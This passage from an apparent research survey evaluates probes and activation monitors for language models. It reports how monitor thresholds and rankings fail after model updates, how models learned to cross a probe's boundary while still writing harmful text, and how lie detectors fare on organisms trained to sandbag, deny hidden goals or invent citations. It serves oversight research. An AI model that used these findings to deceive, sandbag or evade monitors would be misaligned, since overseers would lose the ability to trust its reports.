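Adding the direction makes the model refuse everything, so it looks like a general refusal direction. As a probe, it gives fraudulent and harmless requests the same score, so its AUROC for refusal on those two groups is 0.5. Joad and colleagues' results are similar. Adding almost any category's direction caused the model to refuse all kinds of requests, while removing one usually left most refusals in place.

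In the example, removing the direction while the model processed fraudulent requests would have exposed the problem. Interventions therefore need to be tested on held-out groups as much as probes do. A successful intervention on familiar prompts shows that the direction can affect the model's behaviour on those prompts, but the model may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism on new ones.

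The direction that best predicts a concept may also be a poor choice for changing the model's behaviour, and vice versa. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a family of directions for three concepts in three models. In every main comparison, the best direction for prediction differed from the best one for changing behaviour, which was closer to the difference of means. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that the difference of means had larger effects than logistic regression even when the two were about equally accurate.

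### Prediction without control

It is also common for probes to predict an outcome that interventions fail to change. Kirin's probes predicted whether a small reasoning model would answer correctly, but none of the seven ways Kirin tried of choosing a direction to add to the model's activations consistently changed its success on held-out questions. The tests were small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

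One explanation, from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), is that adding a direction at a given layer changes the output only to the extent that later computation turns that direction into different words. A concept can therefore be easy to read from an activation yet lie along a direction that has almost no effect on the next word. In some of the paper's experiments, adding directions worked only at late layers, even though the concepts were present at earlier layers.

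Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also moved towards "true".

When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had raised the share of falsehoods affirmed from 5% to 65%, for example, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 57%. This suggests that the persona doesn't change the answer mainly by changing an internal representation of truth.

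A second probe, which read the activation at the position of the answer, predicted the model's answers even better. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, yet it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A correlation of 0.94 "explains" 88% of the variance in the statistical sense, but that does not show that the direction causes the answer.

Ghosh is fairly confident of the persona's effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The model may also carry the same information along several directions, so that the others still affect its answers after one is removed. Similarly, when Fomin deleted 14 shortcut features, the probe's AUROC hardly changed. The small effect of removal therefore shows that the answers depend little on the probe's direction, but the model may still have another representation of truth that affects them.

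The more immediate problem for a monitor is that the probe's readings followed the persona. An operator using such a probe to check facts would see false statements rated as true. An operator using it to detect lies would need to know whether the persona had changed what the model believed or only what it would say. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) helps with the first of these problems by comparing falsehoods that the historical figure would have believed with falsehoods on the same topic that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a probe that scores them differently must be responding to something other than present-day truth.

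Removing a direction could not have replaced that comparison, because it only tests whether the model's answers depend on the direction. An operator also needs to know whether the probe's readings mean the same thing under a new persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness change with the persona, as does the probes' performance. Personas are therefore another group to hold out, even for a probe whose direction has passed an intervention test on the default assistant.

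## Probes carried over to new model versions

Researchers can also hold out new versions of a model, and they test probes on these in three ways. With a frozen probe, they apply the original weights to the activations of a fine-tuned descendant of the original model. With a mapped probe, they work out how the original model's activations correspond to those of an unrelated model, then use the probe on that model. With a retrained probe, they use the original method to fit new weights to labelled activations from the new model.

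If a frozen probe still works on the new model, the update has left the probe's direction usable, while success with a mapped probe means that the two models organise the relevant information in similar ways. Both tests hold out the new model, because no labelled activations from it were used to train the probe. Retraining the probe uses such activations, so it shows that the property is decodable in the new model but not how the old probe's weights will behave, which an operator who has already deployed that probe also needs to know. Fomin's results on different models all come from retrained probes, so they test the method of training probes rather than the transfer of a trained probe.

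A frozen probe can also fail on a new model version because it never transferred between datasets, even on the original model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sensibly checks a truth probe on the original model with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing before scoring it on fine-tuned versions.

### Rotated directions and working probes

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor is the developer's chat model, and the other is a reasoning model made by distillation, or fine-tuning on text from a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound alarming with unsafe prompts that use the same words. Tsatsos tested the probes on types of prompt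 absent from training.

The table gives the change in AUROC for each successor. The angle is between the two models' difference-of-means directions for safe and unsafe prompts.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: change, angle | Chat: change, angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003, 34.9° | −0.006, 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011, 35.1° | +0.017, 24.2° |
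| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003, 31.2° | +0.027, 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010, 30.5° | +0.006, 17.1° |

The angle is not a useful warning of a loss. For example, a direction can rotate by 30° without affecting the probe. Suppose activations have two entries, the probe's direction is (1, 0) with a threshold of 0, and individual prompts scatter equally around the averages below.

| | Average safe prompt | Average unsafe prompt | Angle | Gap in probe score |
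| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | – | 2 |
| Successor A | (−1, −0.58) | (1, 0.58) | 30° | 2 |
| Successor B | (−0.87, −0.5) | (0.87, 0.5) | 30° | 1.73 |
| Successor C | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0° | 2 |

In successor A, the classes have moved apart along the second entry, which the probe ignores, so every score is the same as before. In successor B, the classes are as far apart as before, but the direction between them has rotated by 30°, so the gap between their probe scores shrinks to cos 30°, or 87%, of its old size. If the scores are normally distributed, that would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to 0.87. Successor C has no rotation and the same AUROC as the base model, but the threshold now flags most safe prompts.

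On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by a probe trained on the successor, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines. This suggests that part of the rotation was harmless, as in successor A. The evidence is weak because it comes from four model families and the chat models don't show the same pattern. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the angles probably reflect a general change in the activations.

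The AUROC results are less precise than they appear in the table. The confidence intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because the test folds share training data. Tsatsos also dropped a set of successors trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations were almost identical to those of the base models, so they were not a real test of whether probes carry over.

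How well a probe carries over also depends on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that probes carried over from base to post-trained models with little loss when they read the tokens of a text, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer.

### The same probes against the words alone

A word-based classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model is running, so it would pass any test of transfer between models. A frozen probe that relied on vocabulary might pass for much the same reason. Tsatsos therefore compared the probes with text-only classifiers trained on the same XSTest prompts, and tested both on OR-Bench, whose toxic prompts and alarming but harmless prompts come from different authors.

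| | XSTest | OR-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

The probes' lead of 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on OR-Bench. Moving the probes to the successor models changed their OR-Bench AUROC by only −0.015 to +0.053, so changing the dataset hurt the probes far more than changing the model. The Llama probe transferred well to its successor but was still barely better than counting character sequences on OR-Bench.

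### Fine-tunes that lower the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after applying 12 kinds of update to the models. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, reduced the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning caused a drop that large in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

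Probes for some properties degraded much more often than probes for others. Across all the updates, scores fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests of probes for private information, compared with 36% for harmfulness and 8% for a probe that separates safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. Some of the fine-tunes trained the models to remove private information from text, which may have changed the activations that the privacy probes use.

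Duan counts 2,520 cases, but these are combinations of layer, random seed, property and update on only two models. Three of the seven fine-tuning conditions repeat three others with the added weights merged into the model, and their results are nearly identical, so the fine-tuning figures come from about eight distinct fine-tunes.

Duan's results still conflict with those of Tsatsos, who found almost no loss on harmfulness. Duan's probes read a single token at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and chose the best layer using the base model. A poor choice of layers could explain part of the difference, but neither study tested this, and the two also used different fine-tuned models.

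In most of Duan's cases, the information the probes relied on was still present in the updated model's activations. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A repair that needs no labels also worked well. It runs the same prompts through both versions, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the mapped activations. For privacy probes, this brought AUROC back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

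### Thresholds that move when the ranking doesn't

Real model updates can behave like successor C in the example. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and then measured the rate after 16 public model updates. After the update from the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in the study. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than 90% in one.

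A drop in the share of harmful prompts caught is more dangerous than a surge of false alarms, because the false alarms would draw attention, while a monitor that raises fewer alarms looks as if it is working well. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, the share caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, with AUROC still above 0.97.

Most failures occurred when a chat model replaced a base model. Probes did better when one chat model replaced another, with the rate staying within a factor of two in six of eight tests. The two sets of tests also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

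A uniform shift in scores, as in the first section's example, only partly describes these changes. When Shire and Kim shifted the old scores of harmless prompts so that their average matched the new one, they reproduced the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of their later tests. Adjusting the spread as well raised this share to 90.5%.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% (relative) of its target, but this doesn't guarantee the same recall as before. With the threshold reset after Mistral-7B's base-to-chat update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

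Smaller calibration sets work less well. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied a frozen harmfulness probe to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had almost stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. On new prompts, the probe's AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, depending on the layer and the fine-tune, compared with 0.813 for a word-based classifier. Its balanced accuracy averaged only 0.602 at the old threshold and 0.713 after the researchers reset the threshold on 100 harmless prompts.

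Lee and colleagues aimed for 5% false positives and got between 4% and 9%. Chance could account for most of that difference. With 100 prompts to set the threshold and 200 to test it, sampling alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the calibration error would be about 0.3 points. They also reset the threshold after a harmless fine-tune, and balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 points. A threshold chosen to limit false positives need not give the best balance between false positives and false negatives, so this drop isn't necessarily a fault.

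They also fitted probes to the base models that three of their chat models were built on. These probes reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on the same kind of prompts, not far below the 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. Most of the separation therefore seems to come from pretraining, which may be why it survives later fine-tuning. A harmfulness probe that still works is therefore no evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

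### Mapping a probe into an unrelated model

Moving a probe between unrelated models requires translating between their activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B without a translation, and the probes performed at chance even though the two models' activations have the same number of entries.

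Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, built the translation from 600 unlabelled sentences. They ran each sentence i through both models and subtracted each model's average activation, which gave a pair of vectors aᵢ and bᵢ. They then found the rotation R that minimises

Σᵢ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|²

This method is called orthogonal Procrustes. If w is the old probe's direction, R w is the direction for the new model. The table gives AUROCs for 12 ordered pairs drawn from four models.

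| Task | Difference of means, trained on new model | Difference of means, mapped | Logistic regression, mapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hh-rlhf (conversations) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |

Difference-of-means probes transferred at least as well as logistic regression probes on every task. Logistic regression gives more weight to directions along which activations vary little, and those directions matched poorly between models. On TruthfulQA, though, difference of means does worse than logistic regression when both are trained on the new model. The mapped difference-of-means probe reaches 86% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own difference-of-means probe, but only 74% of that of its logistic regression probe.

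Alpman and Altun tried more flexible maps, including neural networks, with up to 20,000 sentences. On unseen sentences, these maps predicted the old model's activations from the new model's better than the rotation did, but the probes they carried across were less accurate. A flexible map reduces its average error by shrinking directions that hardly vary in ordinary text, and probes partly depend on those directions. A mapped probe can work well even if its direction differs from a newly trained probe's. On MATH-500, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.13, yet the mapped probe kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC.

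Mapping did poorly on sycophancy, where the label records whether the model changes its answer to suit the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. Part of the loss is unavoidable because models give in on different prompts, so even a perfect probe of one model's behaviour would make mistakes about another's. The mapped probes also did poorly on attacks hidden in 4,000-token documents, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76. Probes trained on short texts from the new model itself reached only 0.77, so document length was a bigger problem than the mapping.

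Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared example texts and train the probe on those angles, so they don't need to fit a map between models. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on a new model. But a probe that predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model reached 0.79.

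Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model whenever the original labelled texts are available. Training a new probe on four or fewer labelled examples for XSTest, or 57 for MATH-500, worked about as well as mapping the old one, so mapping saves too little labelling to matter unless labels are very hard to get.

### What should trigger a retest

Measures of how much a model has changed are poor guides to when a probe needs retesting. Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B and found that a standard index of similarity between activations was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer they measured, yet false positives more than tripled. It is safer to choose the check based on what has changed.

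| Check | When to repeat it | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Any change to the weights, their precision or the prompt format | About 1,000 harmless prompts like those in current use |
| Ranking | Any fine-tune or new release | Labelled examples from groups absent from training |
| Text-only baseline | Any change in the kind of prompts | The same labelled examples, as text |

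Quantisation belongs in the first row because Duan measured its effect on AUROC but not on false positives at a frozen threshold. Prompt format belongs there because several of Shire and Kim's updates changed the system prompt or chat template along with the weights, and false alarms on XSTest's safe prompts rose up to tenfold with those updates. A new threshold can also produce too many false alarms if it is set on the wrong prompts. When Alpman and Altun set theirs for 5% false positives on harmless prompts from another dataset, 31% of XSTest's safe prompts raised alarms.

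If a model was updated using the probe's own score as a training signal, changing the probe's threshold is not enough. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes models that learned to move their activations across a frozen probe's boundary while still producing mostly harmful text.

The operator can reuse stored labels for the ranking check if they describe the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. Labels that describe the model's behaviour, such as whether it refused or gave in to the user, apply only to the version that produced that behaviour, so the operator has to collect them again after each update.

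## When the labels in the held-out group are in doubt

Labels for a model's behaviour can also be wrong from the start. To label a statement a lie, researchers must infer what the model believes. If they get this wrong, a perfect lie detector will fail the test, and a detector of something else may pass.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples to evaluate a detector of strategic deception. One reason is that misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that only wants to play may whine at the door because whining has worked before, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. To tell reflex from strategy, an experimenter can change what the audience believes and see whether the behaviour adapts. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably acting out of habit.

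The same doubt applies to a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, and the monitor did not catch this. The model may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have learned a habit of writing harsher summaries. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely in such a narrow task. If so, a detector of strategic deception should not flag the summaries, but a test that labels them deceptive would count that as a miss.

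Role-play also puts labels in doubt, because a model may write a lying character's lines as a novelist would, without trying to deceive anyone. MASK, the benchmark that supplied half of Natarajan and colleagues' test sets, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions between its lines of dialogue, as if it were writing fiction.

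A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. They then wrote, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" The same message almost always made Gemini give its real identity after the MASK prompts, but after the Qwen prompt it usually went on calling itself Qwen unless they presented convincing evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had changed Gemini's belief, so the reply "I am Qwen" was honest, although a researcher who knows the truth would label it a lie.

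They rejected the possibility that Gemini was merely obeying its system prompt because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. But obedience could also explain that difference, because a model told to pretend has a role to drop when the user says to stop, while a model told that it *is* Qwen does not. A stronger test would avoid asking about identity and check, for example, whose documentation the model consults to find its own context limit. That would also fit their definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does.

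Some labels are wrong for simpler reasons. In another MASK scenario, a model tells a visitor that church staff know about rodents in the building, then invents reassuring details about where the rodents are. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the model lied about what the staff knew. Researchers also use WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, to elicit deliberately wrong answers. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the questions, and it flagged about 30% as having a wrong or ambiguous answer key, or no correct answer.

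### Why the workarounds fall short

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete. Researchers could look for known falsehoods regardless of intent, but they would still need to establish what the model believes. They could use the model's written reasoning as evidence, but they would then label as honest any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention. A detector that responds only to mentions of deception in the reasoning would pass such a test.

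Another option is to train a false belief into the model by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that treat the belief as true. This does not always work, so researchers still have to check for the belief as they would in any other model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that the training works better when the documents are consistent with one another and state the false fact directly, while the apparent credibility of the sources has little effect. Beliefs set through a prompt are weaker. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models fine-tuned to adopt facts given in the system prompt dropped those facts when users pushed back over several turns. Training a model to hide its belief also removes the easiest evidence that it has one.

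Researchers could instead study agents doing realistic work, where a model's actions can contradict what it says. But any one action has more possible explanations in these settings, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all. The last option is to train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but nobody could confirm this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

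### Thirteen organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples. They first surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour. For three families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. The researchers who trained one sandbagging set wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The evidence for three other families was better, but those models might still have learned only a rule linking inputs to outputs. For example, one model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, and it could have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

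The evidence was strongest for models trained to assume that the user is a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Even so, the model trained to assume the user is a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of new tests.

The choice of base model adds to the doubt, because many organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. When asked about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it gave false confessions 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

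Cooney and colleagues made their own organisms by training seven hidden behaviours into each of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that reason before answering. They excluded one of the 14 organisms because it did not lie consistently enough, which left 13. Two of the behaviours involve the user's gender. Another is to underperform on maths questions asked in English but not in other languages. The other four, adapted from an earlier set called AuditBench, include inventing citations about AI safety. To train each organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's replies, edited them slightly and fine-tuned the model on the edited replies without the prompt.

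The researchers kept only lies for which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. Training had included such reasoning, so the models might just have learned to recite it. To check, the researchers tested some of the models on new tasks. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of new cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. The researchers did not run this check on the four AuditBench behaviours.

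Cooney and colleagues tested the Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes and two other detectors. One is Pacchiardi and colleagues' classifier, which here uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions. The other is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply.

The table gives medians for the first three detectors on prompted lies, then on the organisms' trained lies.

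| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo probe | 0.85, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The two probes had the same AUROC on these lies, so the Apollo probe's lower balanced accuracy probably comes mostly from its threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary chat.

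On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to have higher balanced accuracy on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Part of the judge's trend arises because Llama 3.3 and the older Gemma models do not write out reasoning for it to read. The judge scored 0.60 or less on those models and at least 0.74 on every other model.

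The prompted gender denials help explain why detectors did worse on trained lies. The Apollo probe also failed on the prompted denials, so it handles this kind of lie badly with or without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its drop on the trained organisms to fine-tuning. But this comparison can't show whether fine-tuning made the lie harder to detect or instilled a weaker belief than a prompt that states the user's gender outright.

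### The circularity of checking beliefs

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is circular. To label a statement a lie, they must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a kind of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. It excludes lies that leave no trace in the model's reasoning, and these may matter most in future models.

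The circularity also favours the judge, because it reads the same reasoning that the researchers used to select the lies, so its 0.82 can't show that reading a model's reasoning is generally better than probing its activations. A fairer comparison would use one source to verify the model's beliefs and a different source as input to the detectors. For example, researchers could take the labels from the French translations and give the detectors only the later denial.

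### FAR.AI's tests on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their FIBS probes on seven of these organisms, all built on Qwen 3.6, and on an eighth that they built themselves. Their main probe in this test, axial, is a small transformer that reads six layers of activations. They trained a separate copy for each organism on that organism's activations from the FIBS transcripts, so no probe was trained on denials of hidden goals.

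Each test compared an organism's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it did not have. The researchers removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They also tried two other detectors. The self-report score compares the organism's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

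| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies caught by probe at 2% false positives | Self-report AUROC | Oracle AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promotes a cloud company | 0.997 | 94% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
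| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Underperforms on maths | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 | 0.80 |

At a 2% false positive rate, the probe catches a median of only 40% of lies, even though its AUROC is at least 0.90 on five of the eight, which looks far better than the Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65. The self-report score has about the same median AUROC as the probe. These results give little reason to revise Cooney and colleagues' conclusion that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

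Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared AUROCs directly on the seven shared organisms. The median was 0.94 for their probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. Here they left the reasoning in place and asked no follow-up question. The last row below instead averages their results with the reasoning removed and the follow-up added.

| Probe | AuditBench behaviours | Gender | Maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
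| Did-You-Lie | about 0.74 | about 0.83 | about 0.74 |
| Axial, reasoning kept | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Axial, reasoning removed | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

When the reasoning is removed, the axial probe keeps its lead on the AuditBench behaviours but loses it on the gender organisms. Since both teams kept only lies whose reasoning states the goal, a probe given the reasoning has the same advantage as the judge. Did-You-Lie may benefit too, because it lets the model reason before answering its follow-up question.

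The teams also used different training data, questions and base models, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap. But the probe's design seems to matter. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had median AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so reading more layers and tokens could explain between about half and all of the gap.

### Was the maths organism lying?

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe may have been right about the maths organism, because the model may not believe that it underperforms unless something in the conversation reminds it. They point out that the oracle also did worst on this organism, catching only 6% of its lies. When they put a maths question and the organism's own answer before the denial, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

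Their eighth organism is an example of good evidence for such a claim. It promotes the cloud company only when its system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. It never recommended the company to free customers in 159 tests, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials to them. Its behaviour is a reason, independent of the probe, to call those denials true.

The maths organism's behaviour, however, suggests that it does hold the belief. It underperforms, and on nearly all new problems Cooney and colleagues' versions reasoned about underperforming. This does not prove that the belief is active when a user simply asks about it. But the labels for all eight organisms came from the same procedure, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say of them that "a lie is our inference". If the procedure is too weak for the maths organism, it may also be too weak for organisms on which the probe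 did well.

The reminder experiment has another problem. In the transcripts labelled as lies, the earlier turn contained a maths question and a deliberately wrong answer, while in the honest ones it contained a question on another subject. The probe could have reacted to the wrong answer, since FIBS trained it to detect contradictions within a transcript. AUROC also rose on the other seven organisms, so the reminder seems to make lies easier to detect in general. A better control would follow the same wrong answer with a true denial, such as the model denying that it promotes a cloud company when it doesn't.

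A rough calculation shows how many labels would have to be wrong. Suppose a share m of the supposed lies are honest and score like the other honest replies. If the detector's AUROC on real lies is A, the test will report

AUROC = (1 − m) × A + m × 0.5

The probe's median AUROC on the other seven organisms is 0.91. For it to perform that well on the maths organism's real lies, 68% of the labels would have to be wrong. For the oracle, whose median is 0.96, the figure is 35%. Both detectors used the same labels, so wrong labels alone can't explain both results. If the oracle ranked every real lie perfectly, its AUROC of 0.80 on the maths organism would mean that 40% of the labels were wrong, which is the most its score allows. Even then, the probe's AUROC on the real lies would be only 0.72.

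This calculation assumes that an honest denial scores the same whatever it is about, which may not be true. For free customers, the cloud organism's true denials of promoting the company scored above its other true denials, with an AUROC of 0.745. The subject of the question could therefore account for some of the oracle's 0.80. Asking the unmodified Qwen model the same questions would show how much, because its denials are all true.

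### When a failure counts against the label

How far a failed test should reduce confidence in a label depends on the detector's record. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the label is right. Let s be the detector's chance of success if the label is right, and f its chance if the label is wrong. After a failure, the probability that the label is right becomes

q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

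For example, if q = 0.8, f = 0.1 and the detector succeeds on 95% of correctly labelled groups, a failure lowers the probability that the label is correct from 80% to 18%. If the detector succeeds on half of those groups, the probability falls to 69%. The axial probe reached 0.90 on five of the other seven organisms. At that success rate, a failure would lower the probability to 56%, which is reason to investigate the label but not enough to reject it.

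The gender organisms show why the probe's record isn't strong enough to do more. The probe missed more than half of their lies, but the labels were probably right, since the organisms' behaviour on new tasks supports them and both the oracle and the self-report score had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Agreement among the three detectors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend on the same organism's processing of the same conversation.

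Researchers could excuse any failure of a detector by doubting the label afterwards. To prevent this, they should choose a test of belief before scoring the detector and apply it to every group, including those where the detector succeeds. The test should rely on what the model does in tasks where the belief matters. If a group fails the test, they can report results with and without that group. An explanation for a detector's failure should also make a prediction that could turn out false. The claim about the maths organism does this once the reminder experiment has a proper control.

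Removing a group changes only the conclusions the study can support about lying. An auditor looking for sandbagging needs to find a model that underperforms and denies it, whether or not the model believes its denial. Using the axial probe at a 2% false positive rate, the auditor would have missed 95% of the maths organism's denials.

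## Probes in production and in a blind competition

Most of the tests so far use data that the researchers chose themselves. A monitor in production has to handle whatever users send, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tests of probes built for this. In July 2026, a lie-detection competition scored detectors on data the entrants could not see.

### Long inputs at Google DeepMind

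In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations, including harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The test data also included very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Each very long prompt contains a short request and whole code repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

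The ordinary user prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for testing came from another. The researchers set thresholds using validation data that contained only short prompts. The table gives the false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts, then the miss rate for each kind of attack, all in percent.

| Detector | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks | Multi-turn attacks | Jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
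| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
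| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The ordinary linear probe missed almost every long attack because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose an attack of 100 tokens scores 5 on every token, and the surrounding code averages −1. The attack alone averages 5, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens containing it averages −0.999, almost the same as the code. Even if an attention probe gave each attack token 100 times the weight of a code token, the attack would receive only about 1% of the total weight.

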